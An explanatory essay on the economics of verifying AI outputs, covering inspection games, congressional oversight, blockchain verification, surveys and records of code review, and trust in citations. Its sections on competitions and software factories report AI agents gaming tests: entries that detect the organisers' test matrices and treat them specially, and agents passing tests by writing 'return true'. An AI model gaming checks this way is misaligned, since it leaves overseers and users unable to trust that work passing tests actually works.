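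No cell of the table is stable. If the company never checks, the contractor cuts corners. The company then does better by checking, which gives the contractor a reason to take care. But once every function is good, the checks find nothing, so the company stops checking and the contractor cuts corners again. The only stable outcome is for each side to choose at random, with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

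Let c be the share of functions the company checks and e the share that are faulty. Cutting corners always brings in g and costs F with probability c × d, so the contractor breaks even when

g = c × d × F, so c = g/(dF) = 10/(0.8 × 200) = 6.25%

A check always costs k and saves B with probability e × d, so the company breaks even when

k = e × d × B, so e = k/(dB) = 8/(0.8 × 100) = 10%

The company therefore checks one function in sixteen, and one function in ten is faulty. Faults and checks together cost it $10 per function, compared with $100 if it never checked and the contractor always cut corners, and most of that $90 saving comes from functions that nobody checked.

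The penalty doesn't appear in the formula for the fault rate. If the company doubles F to $400, it can halve its checking to about 3%, but one function in ten is still faulty. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes the same problem in deterrence policy. In the classical game, neither the penalty nor the gain from a crime affects the crime rate. The paper argues that a model with finite populations removes this paradox.

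Even in the classical game, the company has other ways to lower the fault rate. If a check costs 80 cents instead of $8, the break-even fault rate falls from 10% to 1%, which is a good argument for automatic tests. The company could also keep the penalty money, which would raise the value of catching a fault from $100 to $300 and lower the fault rate to 3.3%.

### Committing to a rate

The fault rate stays at 10% in this game because the company checks only when it expects a check to pay for itself. The company would do much better to promise to check a random 7% of functions. If the contractor believed the promise, cutting corners would lose it an average of $1.20 per function, so it would always take care and the checks would find no faults. The checks would cost the company 56 cents per function.

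If the contractor knows that the checking rate is zero, the expected penalty is also zero, even if the contract sets F at a million dollars. So a test file won't deter a contractor who knows that nobody will ever run it. A known rate of 5% wouldn't deter the contractor either, because the expected penalty of $8 is less than the $10 saved. In practice, contractors differ in how much they gain by cutting corners, so raising the rate would probably deter a few more at a time.

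The promise to check is hard to keep because, when it makes the contractor careful, the checks look unnecessary. After a year of clean results, a manager looking for savings will see a budget for checks that have never caught anything. If the company quietly stops checking and the contractor finds out, the faults come back. The company can guard against this by writing the rate of checking into the contract, or by having a program pick functions at random and block their release until someone has tested them.

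Committing to a checking rate also deters only the faults that the check can find. If the company's check had a 5% chance of catching a missed grace period, the company would have to check every function just to make the contractor break even. If the chance were lower, even checking every function would not be enough at that penalty. The agent's own twelve tests could not have caught this fault.

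Deterrence also doesn't help with mistakes the producer can't avoid. If 3% of functions were wrong despite the contractor's best efforts, checking 7% of all functions would catch only about one in eighteen of the wrong ones.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress itself checks some of what the agencies do for violations. With a "fire alarm", it sets up procedures for citizens and interest groups to complain, and looks into a matter only when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that fire alarms are more efficient for Congress, so legislators who seem to be doing nothing haven't necessarily abandoned their duty.

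The company's random 7% is a police patrol. With a fire alarm, the company would check a function only after a customer complained about a bill. The contractor's calculation is the same as before, except that c is now the chance that a fault leads to a complaint. If the company investigates every complaint and more than 6.25% of faults lead to one, the contractor does better by taking care. Customers then have no faults to complain about, so the company pays only for checks prompted by false alarms. This is the best case for an unused check, because the check protects customers even though nobody runs it.

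The number of people affected makes a large difference. Suppose each overcharged customer has a 1% chance of noticing and complaining. If the function overcharges 500 customers, there is a 99% chance that at least one complains. But if an AI system writes a memo for one reader with the same 1% chance of noticing a mistake, c is far below the break-even rate.

Complaints also depend on who loses from the error. The customer in the billing example would pay $3.33 too much on a $1,000 invoice, which might not seem worth a phone call. If the function charged too little, customers would have no reason to complain. Victims sometimes can't know they have lost anything, as when an AI-written program leaks their data to someone who keeps quiet about it. When many people share a small loss, each may leave the complaint to somebody else.

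Political scientists still disagreed about the value of such oversight a decade later. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one group of scholars who thought that legislators in effect give up control when they delegate, and another who assumed that oversight was enough to prevent this.

### The verifier's dilemma

A fire alarm relies on people who notice harm in their daily lives. When finding an error takes deliberate work, someone needs a reason to do it. Luu and colleagues described this problem in blockchains in 2015 and called it the verifier's dilemma.

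A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep without a central authority. Computers called miners race to add the next block of transactions, and the winner earns new coins. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, explain that the other miners are supposed to verify the new block, but nobody pays them to. Verifying puts a miner behind in the next race, but a miner who skips it may build on an invalid block and lose the reward. *It Takes Two* (2024) notes that miners are most tempted to skip verification when nearly all blocks are valid, because a check will then almost never find an invalid one.

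In July 2015, Bitcoin miners with about half of the network's computing power were building on new blocks without fully validating them. By the early morning of 4 July, 95% of recent blocks carried a signal that their miners would enforce a new set of rules. A small miner who hadn't upgraded then produced a block that was invalid under those rules. Some of the miners who weren't fully validating blocks built on it, and the invalid chain grew to six blocks in an hour and forty minutes.

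Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks* lists who mined the six invalid blocks. BTC Nuggets mined the first, which contained 98 ordinary transactions. F2Pool and AntPool, two groups of miners, produced the other five, which contained none. Empty blocks are typical of miners who haven't read the previous block, since they can't tell which transactions it already includes. The network eventually discarded all six blocks, and several large miners lost over $50,000 in income. Nobody managed to spend the same coins twice during this fork, but another invalid chain, three blocks long, appeared the next day.

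These miners had publicly signalled that they would enforce the rules, and they stood to lose money if they didn't. They skipped validation because it delayed them by a few seconds to tens of seconds per block. In a developers' discussion of the incident, *Fork of invalid blocks due to BIP66 violations*, one participant defended skipping validation for short periods, arguing that invalid blocks are rare, so a miner is right to assume that a new one is valid. He suggested that miners return to full validation after 20 or 30 seconds.

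This reasoning is sound for a single miner and matches the inspection game, in which a check costs more than it saves when the fault rate is below k/(dB). But once half the network reasons this way, a single bad block can start a chain of them. Lightweight wallets don't validate blocks, so their users had no protection of their own. Ranvier (2015) quotes the developer Peter Todd as saying that these users trust other people to check the rules for them.

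The time that checking takes also matters. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) found that the dilemma had little effect on Ethereum, another large blockchain, at the time, but projected a larger effect as blocks grew and took longer to verify.

### Results that stand unless someone objects

Some blockchain systems use the possibility of a check as their main safeguard. An optimistic rollup processes transactions away from the main blockchain and posts the results there. The main blockchain accepts each result unless someone successfully challenges it within a fixed period. Arbitrum, one of these systems, typically allows 6.4 days.

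Settling a challenge can take very little work. In the method that Teutsch and Reitwießner describe, the two sides narrow down the part of the computation they disagree about until one step is left, which the blockchain checks. If they halve the disputed part each time, a dispute over a million-step computation takes about twenty rounds. Noticing an error takes more work, because a challenger has to redo the computation first.

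The system therefore needs at least one person who checks the results. In *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) calculate how well such a system works if everyone cares only about money. In their example, a check costs $1. Someone who posts a false result can steal $1 billion if nobody catches it, but if checkers do catch it, the poster loses a $1 million deposit to them. Checkers who let a false result through lose $100,000 each.

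| Checkers | How often each one checks | Chance that at least one checks | False results per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 12 | 43.8% | 99.9% | 3.4 |

With twelve checkers, each relies on the others and must share any reward, so each checks less. The chance that someone checks stays the same, but false results become almost four times as common. Mamageishvili and Felten conclude that a rollup should have as few checkers as possible, plus some spares in case one goes offline. False results are very rare in both cases because the deposits are far larger than the $1 cost of a check. A company that uses a free AI-written library usually has no deposit to claim if it finds a bug, and may assume that other users have tested the library.

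*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) finds that honest behaviour isn't stable even with one producer and one checker, so free-riding isn't the whole problem. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that any scheme in which checkers report only "Success" or "Fail" has no stable outcome where the producer is always honest and the checkers always do their work. If the producer never cheats, a checker can report "Success" without looking and be right every time.

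If a system pays people for every check, they can collect the money without looking. If it pays only for the errors they find, they lose interest when errors are rare. Teutsch and Reitwießner therefore propose paying for errors and making sure that some exist. About once in a thousand tasks, their system forces the producer to submit a wrong answer, and anyone who reports it wins a jackpot. If a check costs $8 and catches 80% of errors, the jackpot has to be at least $10,000 to make checking worthwhile. They estimate that the extra fee for verification would be 5 to 50 times the cost of the task.

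A cheaper method is to test whether the checkers are paying attention. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) reports that Arbitrum introduced such tests, which penalise checkers who don't respond. Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, proposes a version in which a randomly chosen checker must occasionally supply two numbers that can be known only by redoing the computation. A checker who doesn't answer in time loses part of a deposit. In Lee's model, testing in fewer than 1% of rounds, with penalties under $1,000, is enough to keep all the checkers attentive and the producer honest. This method also relies on a commitment to check at a small rate, but it checks the checkers instead of the producer. The result is theoretical and assumes that all checkers face the same costs.

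A company could test its own reviewers in a similar way, by occasionally asking the person who approved an invoice function to work out the interest on a randomly chosen invoice by hand, using the customer's contract. Someone who had approved the function without reading the contract would probably forget the grace period.

### Time to object and harm that can be undone

Even an attentive checker needs enough time and a working way to object. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update*, about lowering the minimum challenge period for rollups from seven days to five, explains the original seven days. If attackers took control of the main blockchain and blocked every challenge, its users would need about six days to detect the attack and organise a response. That left one day for an honest challenger to object and win the dispute.

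Optimism, a rollup named after this design, spent years without a working challenge system. Cryptonewz (2024) reports that it launched a version in 2021 but quickly scrapped it after finding problems. OP Labs released a replacement on 10 June 2024 (The Block, *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization*, 2024). Until then, users had to trust a security council to return their money.

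The waiting period protects users only because money can't leave the rollup until the period ends. A successful challenge cancels the false result before anyone can withdraw the funds. If withdrawals were immediate, the challenger might prove the fraud after the thief had already withdrawn the money.

Companies can handle some AI outputs in the same way. An agent's invoices could stay as drafts for three days while someone tests the function, and the company could refund a wrong bill even after sending it. But nobody can take back a leaked password or an email that a customer has already read, so in these cases the waiting period has to come before the agent acts. Waiting slows the work down, and it protects the company only if someone uses the time to test the function.

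### When the producer is an AI model

Unlike the contractor in the inspection game, a language model that writes the same function neither keeps the $10 nor pays the $200, so the penalty has to influence somebody who can improve the model's work.

The prospect of a check would most obviously affect the model's developer, who could lose customers or face claims for damages. But a single fault probably worries a developer very little, since the customer would have to notice it, trace it to the model and then bother to claim or leave. If one fault in a hundred led to a $200 claim, the expected penalty per fault would be $2, well below the $10 saved.

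But a developer's decisions about training and testing affect everything the model writes, not just one function. Suppose a developer saves $10 on each of a million functions by skimping on this work, and 10% of them are faulty as a result. An independent auditor who checked 300 functions at random and caught 80% of the faults in them would almost certainly find some, and on average about 24. If publishing that result cost the developer more than $10 million in business, skimping wouldn't pay. An audit this small could then protect the users of all the other functions, but only if customers read it and can switch to another supplier.

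Checks can also affect the model through training, as when developers use verifiable rewards. A user's later check has no such effect unless the developer collects the result and trains on it. The effect on the model depends on how its training scored each kind of mistake. If a wrong answer and no answer both score zero, guessing always raises the expected score. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one instead scores −1, as at the two ends of the scale in First Proof's third round, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely right than wrong.

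In both cases the producer responds to the checks someone actually runs. If it also knows exactly what those checks will be, it can improve its results on them without improving anything else.

### Tests that the producer knows in advance

*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming competition held in the summer of 2026. Participants wrote fast programs for QR factorisation, a standard calculation that splits a matrix (a table of numbers) into two simpler ones. The organisers invited people to enter with their AI agents. They ran each entry on 22 test cases, then timed and checked it on another 12, and ranked the entries that passed everything by speed. The winner was 107 times faster than the organisers' baseline, which used a routine from the chip maker NVIDIA.

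Fountoulakis and colleagues then ran the top five entries on 1,050 further cases, using the organisers' own matrix generator and answer checker. Every entry failed at least three times, while the baseline never failed. The last column of the table shows each entry's chance of passing, calculated from these failure rates, if the organisers had instead drawn 12 new cases at random from the audit's mix.

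| Entry | Failures in the original 12 cases | Failures in 1,050 audit cases | Chance of passing 12 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 0 | 155 | 15% |
| Second place | 0 | 46 | 58% |
| Third place | 0 | 327 | 1% |
| Fourth place | 0 | 3 | 97% |
| Fifth place | 0 | 357 | 1% |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Four of the five entries contained code that detected how the organisers' program built its matrices and treated those matrices specially. One checked four matrices in a batch and, if they matched a certain pattern, processed only 768 of their 1,024 columns.

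The organisers checked every entry, but their tests could not catch a fault that appeared only on other matrices, and the prize went to the fastest entry that passed. Participants therefore had a strong reason to be right on the kinds of matrices the organisers used and little reason to be right on others. The fourth-placed entry shows the difference. When it fell back on a standard routine, it passed every time, and its three failures all came from its own faster methods.

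This doesn't prove that anyone meant to cheat. Programmers often write special code for special cases, and doing less work on a matrix with a simple structure can be legitimate. The audit also doesn't show that AI agents game tests more than people do, because it had no comparison group of entries written without agents. Fountoulakis and colleagues cite James Demmel and co-authors, specialists in this kind of software, who do think an AI system is more likely than a human developer to game tests aggressively. Demmel and his co-authors design their tests to make gaming difficult, but say they have no proof that this is enough.

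Agents can make many more attempts. One newcomer to QR factorisation made more than 1,500 submissions with a coding agent in two weeks and came twelfth out of 183. Another newcomer ran nearly 2,000 experiments with agents in fifteen days and came fifth. That entry failed more often in the audit than any other.

With that many attempts, new test cases alone wouldn't be enough. An entry as unreliable as the winner would have a 15% chance of passing 12 new cases on a single try, but an 80% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. The organisers would do better to close the competition and then test each entry once on cases drawn at random, much as election auditors draw ballots only after officials have reported a count. A rare fault could still get through, since the fourth-placed entry would have about a 75% chance of passing a hundred new cases.

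## Do people check AI outputs when they can?

How much protection a check gives depends on c, the chance that someone runs it on a faulty output. Researchers can rarely measure c, because nobody knows which unchecked outputs were faulty. They can instead measure how often people check at all, either from records of what people did or by asking them. Records are better evidence, since people forget and may describe what they think they should have done.

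### One company's review records

The most detailed records come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one software company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on the tools. By April 2026 it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, and the average active developer was opening 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

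Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The table combines the two human review shares with the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

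| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| At least one human review | 89 | 211 |
| A comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. If each reviewer had kept handling the same number, people would have reviewed only about 43% of the total. They reviewed 68%, mainly by approving more changes without comment. The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

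A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read the code, since a good change may need no comment. But the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so careful reading would have taken longer. The company's records can't show how long anyone spent reading.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, though He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many kinds of defect. They also describe the company as an unusually favourable place for AI tools, so its output probably grew faster than that of most companies. Its rate of human review was still well above the rate on GitHub, where only about 30% of agents' pull requests had a human reviewer on record.

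### What researchers say they do

Scientists often write programs without a colleague to review them. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts that researchers, nearly all in the United States, gave in July and August 2025. Each researcher described one recent task for which they had used an AI tool, most often ChatGPT, and how they had decided whether the output was acceptable. The table gives the most common checks and two rarer ones, as shares of the 506 accounts clear enough to classify.

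| Check that respondents described | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting its output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot | 16.2% |
| Using knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% |
| Running automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asking another person to review it | 2.0% |

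These are self-reports, and O'Brien and colleagues counted a check only if the respondent mentioned it. Someone who looked at a plot must have run the code, for example, but may not have said so, so the true rates are probably higher. But unit tests and code review were rare in these accounts even among people who knew how to use them. About 29% of the respondents said they regularly used unit tests in their programming, and 34% said they used code review.

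Running a program is a weak check if the person only waits to see whether it crashes. A program that merges two patient tables can drop one patient in ten without showing an error message. Suppose one faulty program in five crashes and the other four give a wrong answer without crashing. If people run every program, c is 100%, but d, the chance of catching the error, is only 20%. With the figures used for the billing function, the expected loss falls from $5,000 to $4,000.

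Respondents' confidence in their judgement of the output was almost unrelated to the number of checks they described (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Confidence was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool (0.33) and how sure they were that they could have done the task alone (0.30). Experienced programmers were more confident than beginners but described much the same checks. So if a colleague assures you that an AI-written analysis is right, you can't infer much about what she did to check it.

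Some respondents also checked less when a mistake was probably more likely. One wrote about their code, "the more complicated it gets, the less I read it". If many people behave this way, c is lower than the average rate of checking would suggest.

### Surveys by companies that serve developers

For its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), Sonar surveyed 1,149 professional developers who had used AI at work. In October 2025, 48% completely agreed that they always checked AI-assisted code before committing it (saving it to the project's history). Sonar's headline is that only 48% always check, but another 27% somewhat agreed with the statement and presumably check most of the time. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits if developers seem to check too little, and the report ends with a recommendation for its own product.

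The survey is more useful for comparing trust with behaviour. Only 4% of the developers fully trusted AI-written code to work correctly, and 61% agreed that it often looks correct but isn't reliable. Yet 14% disagreed even with a statement describing them as careful. Many developers evidently rely on code they doubt. One reason may be the work involved, since 38% said AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's, while 27% said it takes less.

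Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found a similar split in its annual survey, which more than 49,000 people answered. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that developers were using AI tools more but trusting their output less.

Respondents to a smaller survey from April 2026, Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), reported more caution with coding agents. Of about 1,100 respondents, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% stopped agents from making system changes without approval. These answers are compatible with the records from He and colleagues, because a developer may approve each command before an agent runs it and still not read the code it wrote. Approving commands protects her computer from a harmful one, but it wouldn't reveal that an invoice function ignores the ten days' grace.

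### Teams that have stopped reviewing on purpose

At some companies nobody is supposed to read the code. StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems, has a "software factory" where humans must neither write code nor review it. An AI team at the company published these rules in February 2026, and Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes them. Three engineers designed the system, and people now write specifications, choose test scenarios and watch the scores.

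The team learned early on that ordinary tests weren't enough, because its agents passed some by writing "return true", which reports success whether or not the program works. The engineers then described how real customers would use the software and hid these scenarios from the agents. They also had working copies built of services such as Slack and Google Docs, so that the system could run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching the real services. An AI model judges how often the software would have given the customer what they needed.

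StrongDM's code is therefore checked far more often than most human-reviewed code, though not by people. The uncertain term is d. Hidden scenarios make it harder for an agent to write code that merely passes the tests, but the model that judges the result may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the code. StrongDM's policy shows that a security company is willing to work this way, but the Stanford essay gives no figure for the faults that got through, so it is unclear how well the policy works.

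The company that He and colleagues studied moved in the same direction, but less deliberately. Its AI reviewers overtook the human ones within months of the new target, and late in the study the company began to approve some pull requests automatically.

### Sources that readers don't open

AI summaries in search results are among the easiest AI outputs to check, because they link to their sources. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, the Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. People clicked on a link in the summary in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

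The gap between 8% and 15% doesn't prove that summaries caused people to click less, because Google shows summaries for some kinds of question more than others. The 1% is a direct observation, but it doesn't quite measure checking, because some people click on a source to read more about the subject, and others check a summary against an ordinary result or something they already know. Many searches also matter too little to justify a check.

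But the figure shows that the links give little protection by themselves. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 summaries contain an error and that readers are no more likely to open the sources of those 50. At a rate of 1%, they would open a source for ten summaries, of which an average of 0.5 would contain an error. Professional duty doesn't guarantee a check either. Courts have found that lawyers filed briefs citing cases an AI system had invented.

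### Trust in unopened citations

A link that nobody opens can still affect what readers believe. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding and colleagues (2025) had people ask a commercial chatbot questions and rate their trust in its answers. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. The researchers also recorded whether participants checked the citations.

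People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Anyone who opened a random citation could have seen that it didn't support the answer. So at least part of the added trust came from the mere presence of a citation, just as the developer in the billing example was reassured by a test file she hadn't run.

Participants who checked the citations reported less trust than those who didn't. This fits the theory Ding and colleagues were testing, that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. But participants chose whether to check, so the result doesn't show that checking lowered anyone's trust. Some may have opened the sources because they already doubted the answer, while others may have become doubtful after opening a bad one. Separating these explanations would require randomly assigning people to check or not.

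The result weakens the argument that unused checks are at worst useless. Visible sources can reduce protection if they make readers feel safe enough to skip other checks. Suppose a company used to test one function in ten with a check that catches 80% of errors, but now tests only one in twenty because each function comes with references to the contracts. Its expected loss per function rises from $4,600 to $4,800. Ding and colleagues measured trust rather than whether readers skip other checks, so the size of the effect outside the laboratory is unknown.

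A citation is a reasonable basis for trusting an answer when correct answers are more likely than wrong ones to have one. This was often true of human authors, who usually had to find a source before citing it. A language model can attach citations to wrong answers as easily as to right ones, in which case having a citation doesn't make an answer more likely to be correct.

### Reliance and the cost of checking

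People check less when checking is harder. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied on an AI system more when checking its output took more effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five such studies, in which a total of 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people followed wrong advice.

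On this account, people who skip checks may be making a sensible choice rather than being lazy or gullible. Suppose a developer thinks that 5% of an agent's functions are wrong, that a check would catch 80% of the faults, and that a fault she missed would cost her an hour of repair work. A check then saves her an average of

0.05 × 0.8 × 60 minutes = 2.4 minutes

The developer loses time overall if the check takes five minutes and gains time if it takes one. But the hour she would lose to a fault is only her share of the harm. If the fault would also cost customers $100,000, the five-minute check is clearly worth doing, and skipping it, though sensible for her, is bad for everyone else.

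O'Brien and colleagues also cite experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right. An explanation helps if it lets people spot a mistake quickly, as when a route drawn through a maze crosses a wall. If checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, people may take its presence as a good sign and not check it, much as Ding and colleagues' participants did with citations.

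### Scarce verification

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) present a general theory of why checking is scarce. In their account, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. They argue that the value an economy gets from AI depends on how much of the output people can verify.

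The most worrying tasks in their model are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm that deploys unchecked work keeps the savings, while customers and others bear much of the risk. Each firm may therefore have good reason to skip the checks, even if firms would collectively be better off checking more. *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray's summary of the paper for MIT Sloan, quotes Catalini describing the result as "technical debt accumulating behind the scenes".

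The theory also predicts that the supply of reviewers will shrink. People learn to judge work by doing a lot of it, and AI systems are taking over the routine tasks that beginners used to learn from. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. Murray reports that the paper cites research in which employment fell by about 16% among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. If AI caused the fall, it would be an early sign of the problem, but it isn't evidence that firms already lack competent reviewers.

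The model is theoretical, but the records from He and colleagues can be used to test part of it. If a reviewer can write only a limited number of considered reviews a month, the share of pull requests with a human comment should have fallen from 39% to about 19% as the number of requests outgrew the number of reviewers. It fell to 21%. Silent approvals, which take less effort, grew with the number of requests. We would expect both results if human attention were the scarce resource, though records from a single company can't settle the matter.

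The theory has more trouble explaining why people don't open sources when doing so is quick. Catalini and colleagues attribute the early success of chatbots and image generators to people being able to verify their outputs in seconds. Readers of search summaries could also open a source in seconds, but hardly anyone in Pew's records did. Being able to check quickly doesn't give readers a reason to check, and those who expect the summary to be right, and would lose little if it were wrong, may not think a check is worth even five seconds.

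The theory also treats verification as mainly human work, which is less true where a proof assistant can do most of it. The shortage of verification remains for work with no precise specification, such as most reports and analyses. Catalini and colleagues warn against having AI systems check each other to fill it, because shared blind spots can produce false confidence.

### Checks that people leave to others

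People skip checks when they are short of time, but also when they expect someone else to check. A developer may submit code without testing it because a colleague will review it, and the colleague may approve it assuming the developer tested it. An AI reviewer's comments can reassure both of them. With blockchain rollups, each checker did less work when there were more checkers to rely on.

Two half-hearted checks can miss more faults than one careful check. Suppose a careful developer would catch 80% of faults and a careful reviewer 60%, independently of each other. Together they would miss only 8%. If each relied on the other and caught half as many, they would miss 42%, more than twice as many as the careful developer would miss alone. A manager who saw two approvals would still think the change safer. He et al. didn't measure whether reviewers at their company relaxed for this reason,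 but silent approvals grew alongside automated review, which is consistent with it.

People are more likely to make a similar mistake when the same AI writes both the code and its tests. Wang and colleagues note that developers rarely write tests before they ask an AI tool for code, so the tool usually writes both. The user then has to check whether the tests capture what she wanted. Wang and colleagues say this moves the work of checking rather than reducing it, and they think tests save effort mainly when someone writes a requirement down once and reuses it.

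In the billing example, the developer could read the contract and write one test before asking for the function. The test would check that a $1,000 invoice nine days late incurs no interest, because the contract allows ten days' grace. The agent's function would charge $3 and fail the test. She would learn more from this test than from the agent's twelve, because it comes from the contract rather than from the agent's reading of it.

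### When people do check

Reviewers seem to have looked at AI-written code at least as closely as at other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. After the company set its target, the labelled ones also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. Review thinned out because there was so much more code to review. The comparison is a little uncertain, since the company decided which pull requests to label and may have used AI for particular kinds of work.

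How people check also depends on the task. O'Brien and colleagues collected 59 accounts from researchers who used AI for mathematical or scientific computing. Of these, 34 described more than one check, and only 7 relied on running the code alone. Some respondents compared the results with a textbook example or worked out a few values by hand. Among the 88 accounts of debugging, by contrast, 31 mentioned nothing beyond running the code. That is understandable when the aim is to get rid of an error message, but a program that runs without errors can still produce wrong results.

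People often check plots because they have to look at them anyway. Just over half of the accounts of making a plot mentioned inspecting it, and one respondent called the result "literally visually validated". Looking at a plot is a good way to check its colours, labels and chart type, but a poor way to check the numbers behind it, since a bar can have the right colour and the wrong height. Wang and colleagues recommend visual previews to make agents' work easier to verify, but these would have the same limit.

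Professional analysts sometimes check the procedure before the data. O'Brien and colleagues describe an observational study of 22 analysts who checked AI-generated data analyses. The analysts first asked what the tool had done. Once something looked off, they asked whether the data made sense. This is an efficient use of limited time only if errors leave visible signs.

Designers can supply some of the missing prompts to check. According to O'Brien and colleagues, cues that flag likely errors can draw programmers' attention to them, but one study found no change in behaviour when a tool highlighted words the model had given a low probability. Such highlights may mark a harmless variable name and miss a mistake to which the model gave a high probability. A cue has to track the chance of error closely enough to be worth a reader's time, as the confidence scores in Ahuja's document tools partly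 did.

Another method is to make people think about the task before they see the AI's answer. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment in which this reduced overreliance but took participants more effort. A company could require a developer to use the contract to work out the interest on one late invoice before she sees the agent's function. This would take her a few minutes each time, even when the function was right, and busy developers would probably look for a way around the rule.

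## Is the absence of reported errors evidence of correctness?

People who leave checking to others often treat the absence of reported errors as evidence that the work is correct. Suppose the company in the billing example puts its invoice function on GitHub, and a developer at another company finds it a year later. Anyone could have tested the function and nobody has reported a fault, so she infers that it is probably correct and copies it into her own billing system. Whether this is a good inference depends on what other people did with the function during that year.

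### "I would have heard about it by now"

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed this kind of reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). People rely on it constantly. For example, someone who has heard nothing about the Eiffel Tower collapsing can safely assume that it is still standing. But in an article for the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes a friend whom the same reasoning misled. When Goldberg mentioned that extreme poverty in the world had fallen significantly over two decades, the friend denied it because he thought he would have heard about it. In fact, the fall had attracted little news coverage.

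Goldberg gives five conditions that he considers jointly sufficient for knowledge of this kind. *Spreading the Credit* (Palermos, 2015) lists them, and the table applies them to the copied function.

| Goldberg's condition | What it would take for the invoice function |
|---|---|
| Some group tends to report on such matters | Other companies use the function and would report a fault |
| The group reliably uncovers the truth and publicises it | They compare bills with contracts and publish what they find |
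| The group has had enough time | Enough late invoices have gone out since the release |
| The hearer has met no report | The developer knows of no reported fault |
| She would have met a report if there were one | She has read the page where users post faults |

The developer's argument from silence establishes only the fourth row. If no other company uses the function, nobody was in a position to report anything. If someone posted the fault on a forum she never visits, she wouldn't have seen it. A user might also find the missing grace period, correct his own copy and tell nobody. Axel Gelfert's requirement of "epistemic penetration" rules out this last case. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) explain in *The epistemology of absence-based inference* that the requirement means the evidence has to spread beyond whoever first comes across it.

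Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that where coverage is good, lacking enough evidence to justify believing a claim is itself enough evidence to justify believing the claim is false. Catherine Hundleby, in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (2020), adds that such reasoning can justify dismissing a surprising claim. Goldberg's friend dismissed a true claim this way, and a Fox News viewer might do the same by rejecting a reliable report on climate change because Fox hasn't mentioned it. Bondy's *Arguments from Ignorance, Coverage, and Bubbles* (2026) examines the limits of the inference for people who hear from only one circle of sources.

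Goldberg and Palermos disagree about how much the justification of these beliefs depends on society. Goldberg says that two people in the same mental state can differ in how reliable such beliefs are, because one lives in a community with better news sources. Palermos replies that reliable believers in the two communities would have to differ mentally too, since each must have learned what to expect from her own sources. On either view, expectations that suit one community can mislead in another. A developer who has learned that users of a famous library report faults within days can't expect the same from the users of an AI-written function with three downloads.

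### The value of silence

How strongly a lack of reported errors supports correctness depends on coverage, q, the chance that an error, if present, would have been looked for, found and reported by now. Let e again be the chance that an output is wrong, before we know whether anyone has reported an error. Assume that people never report errors in correct outputs.

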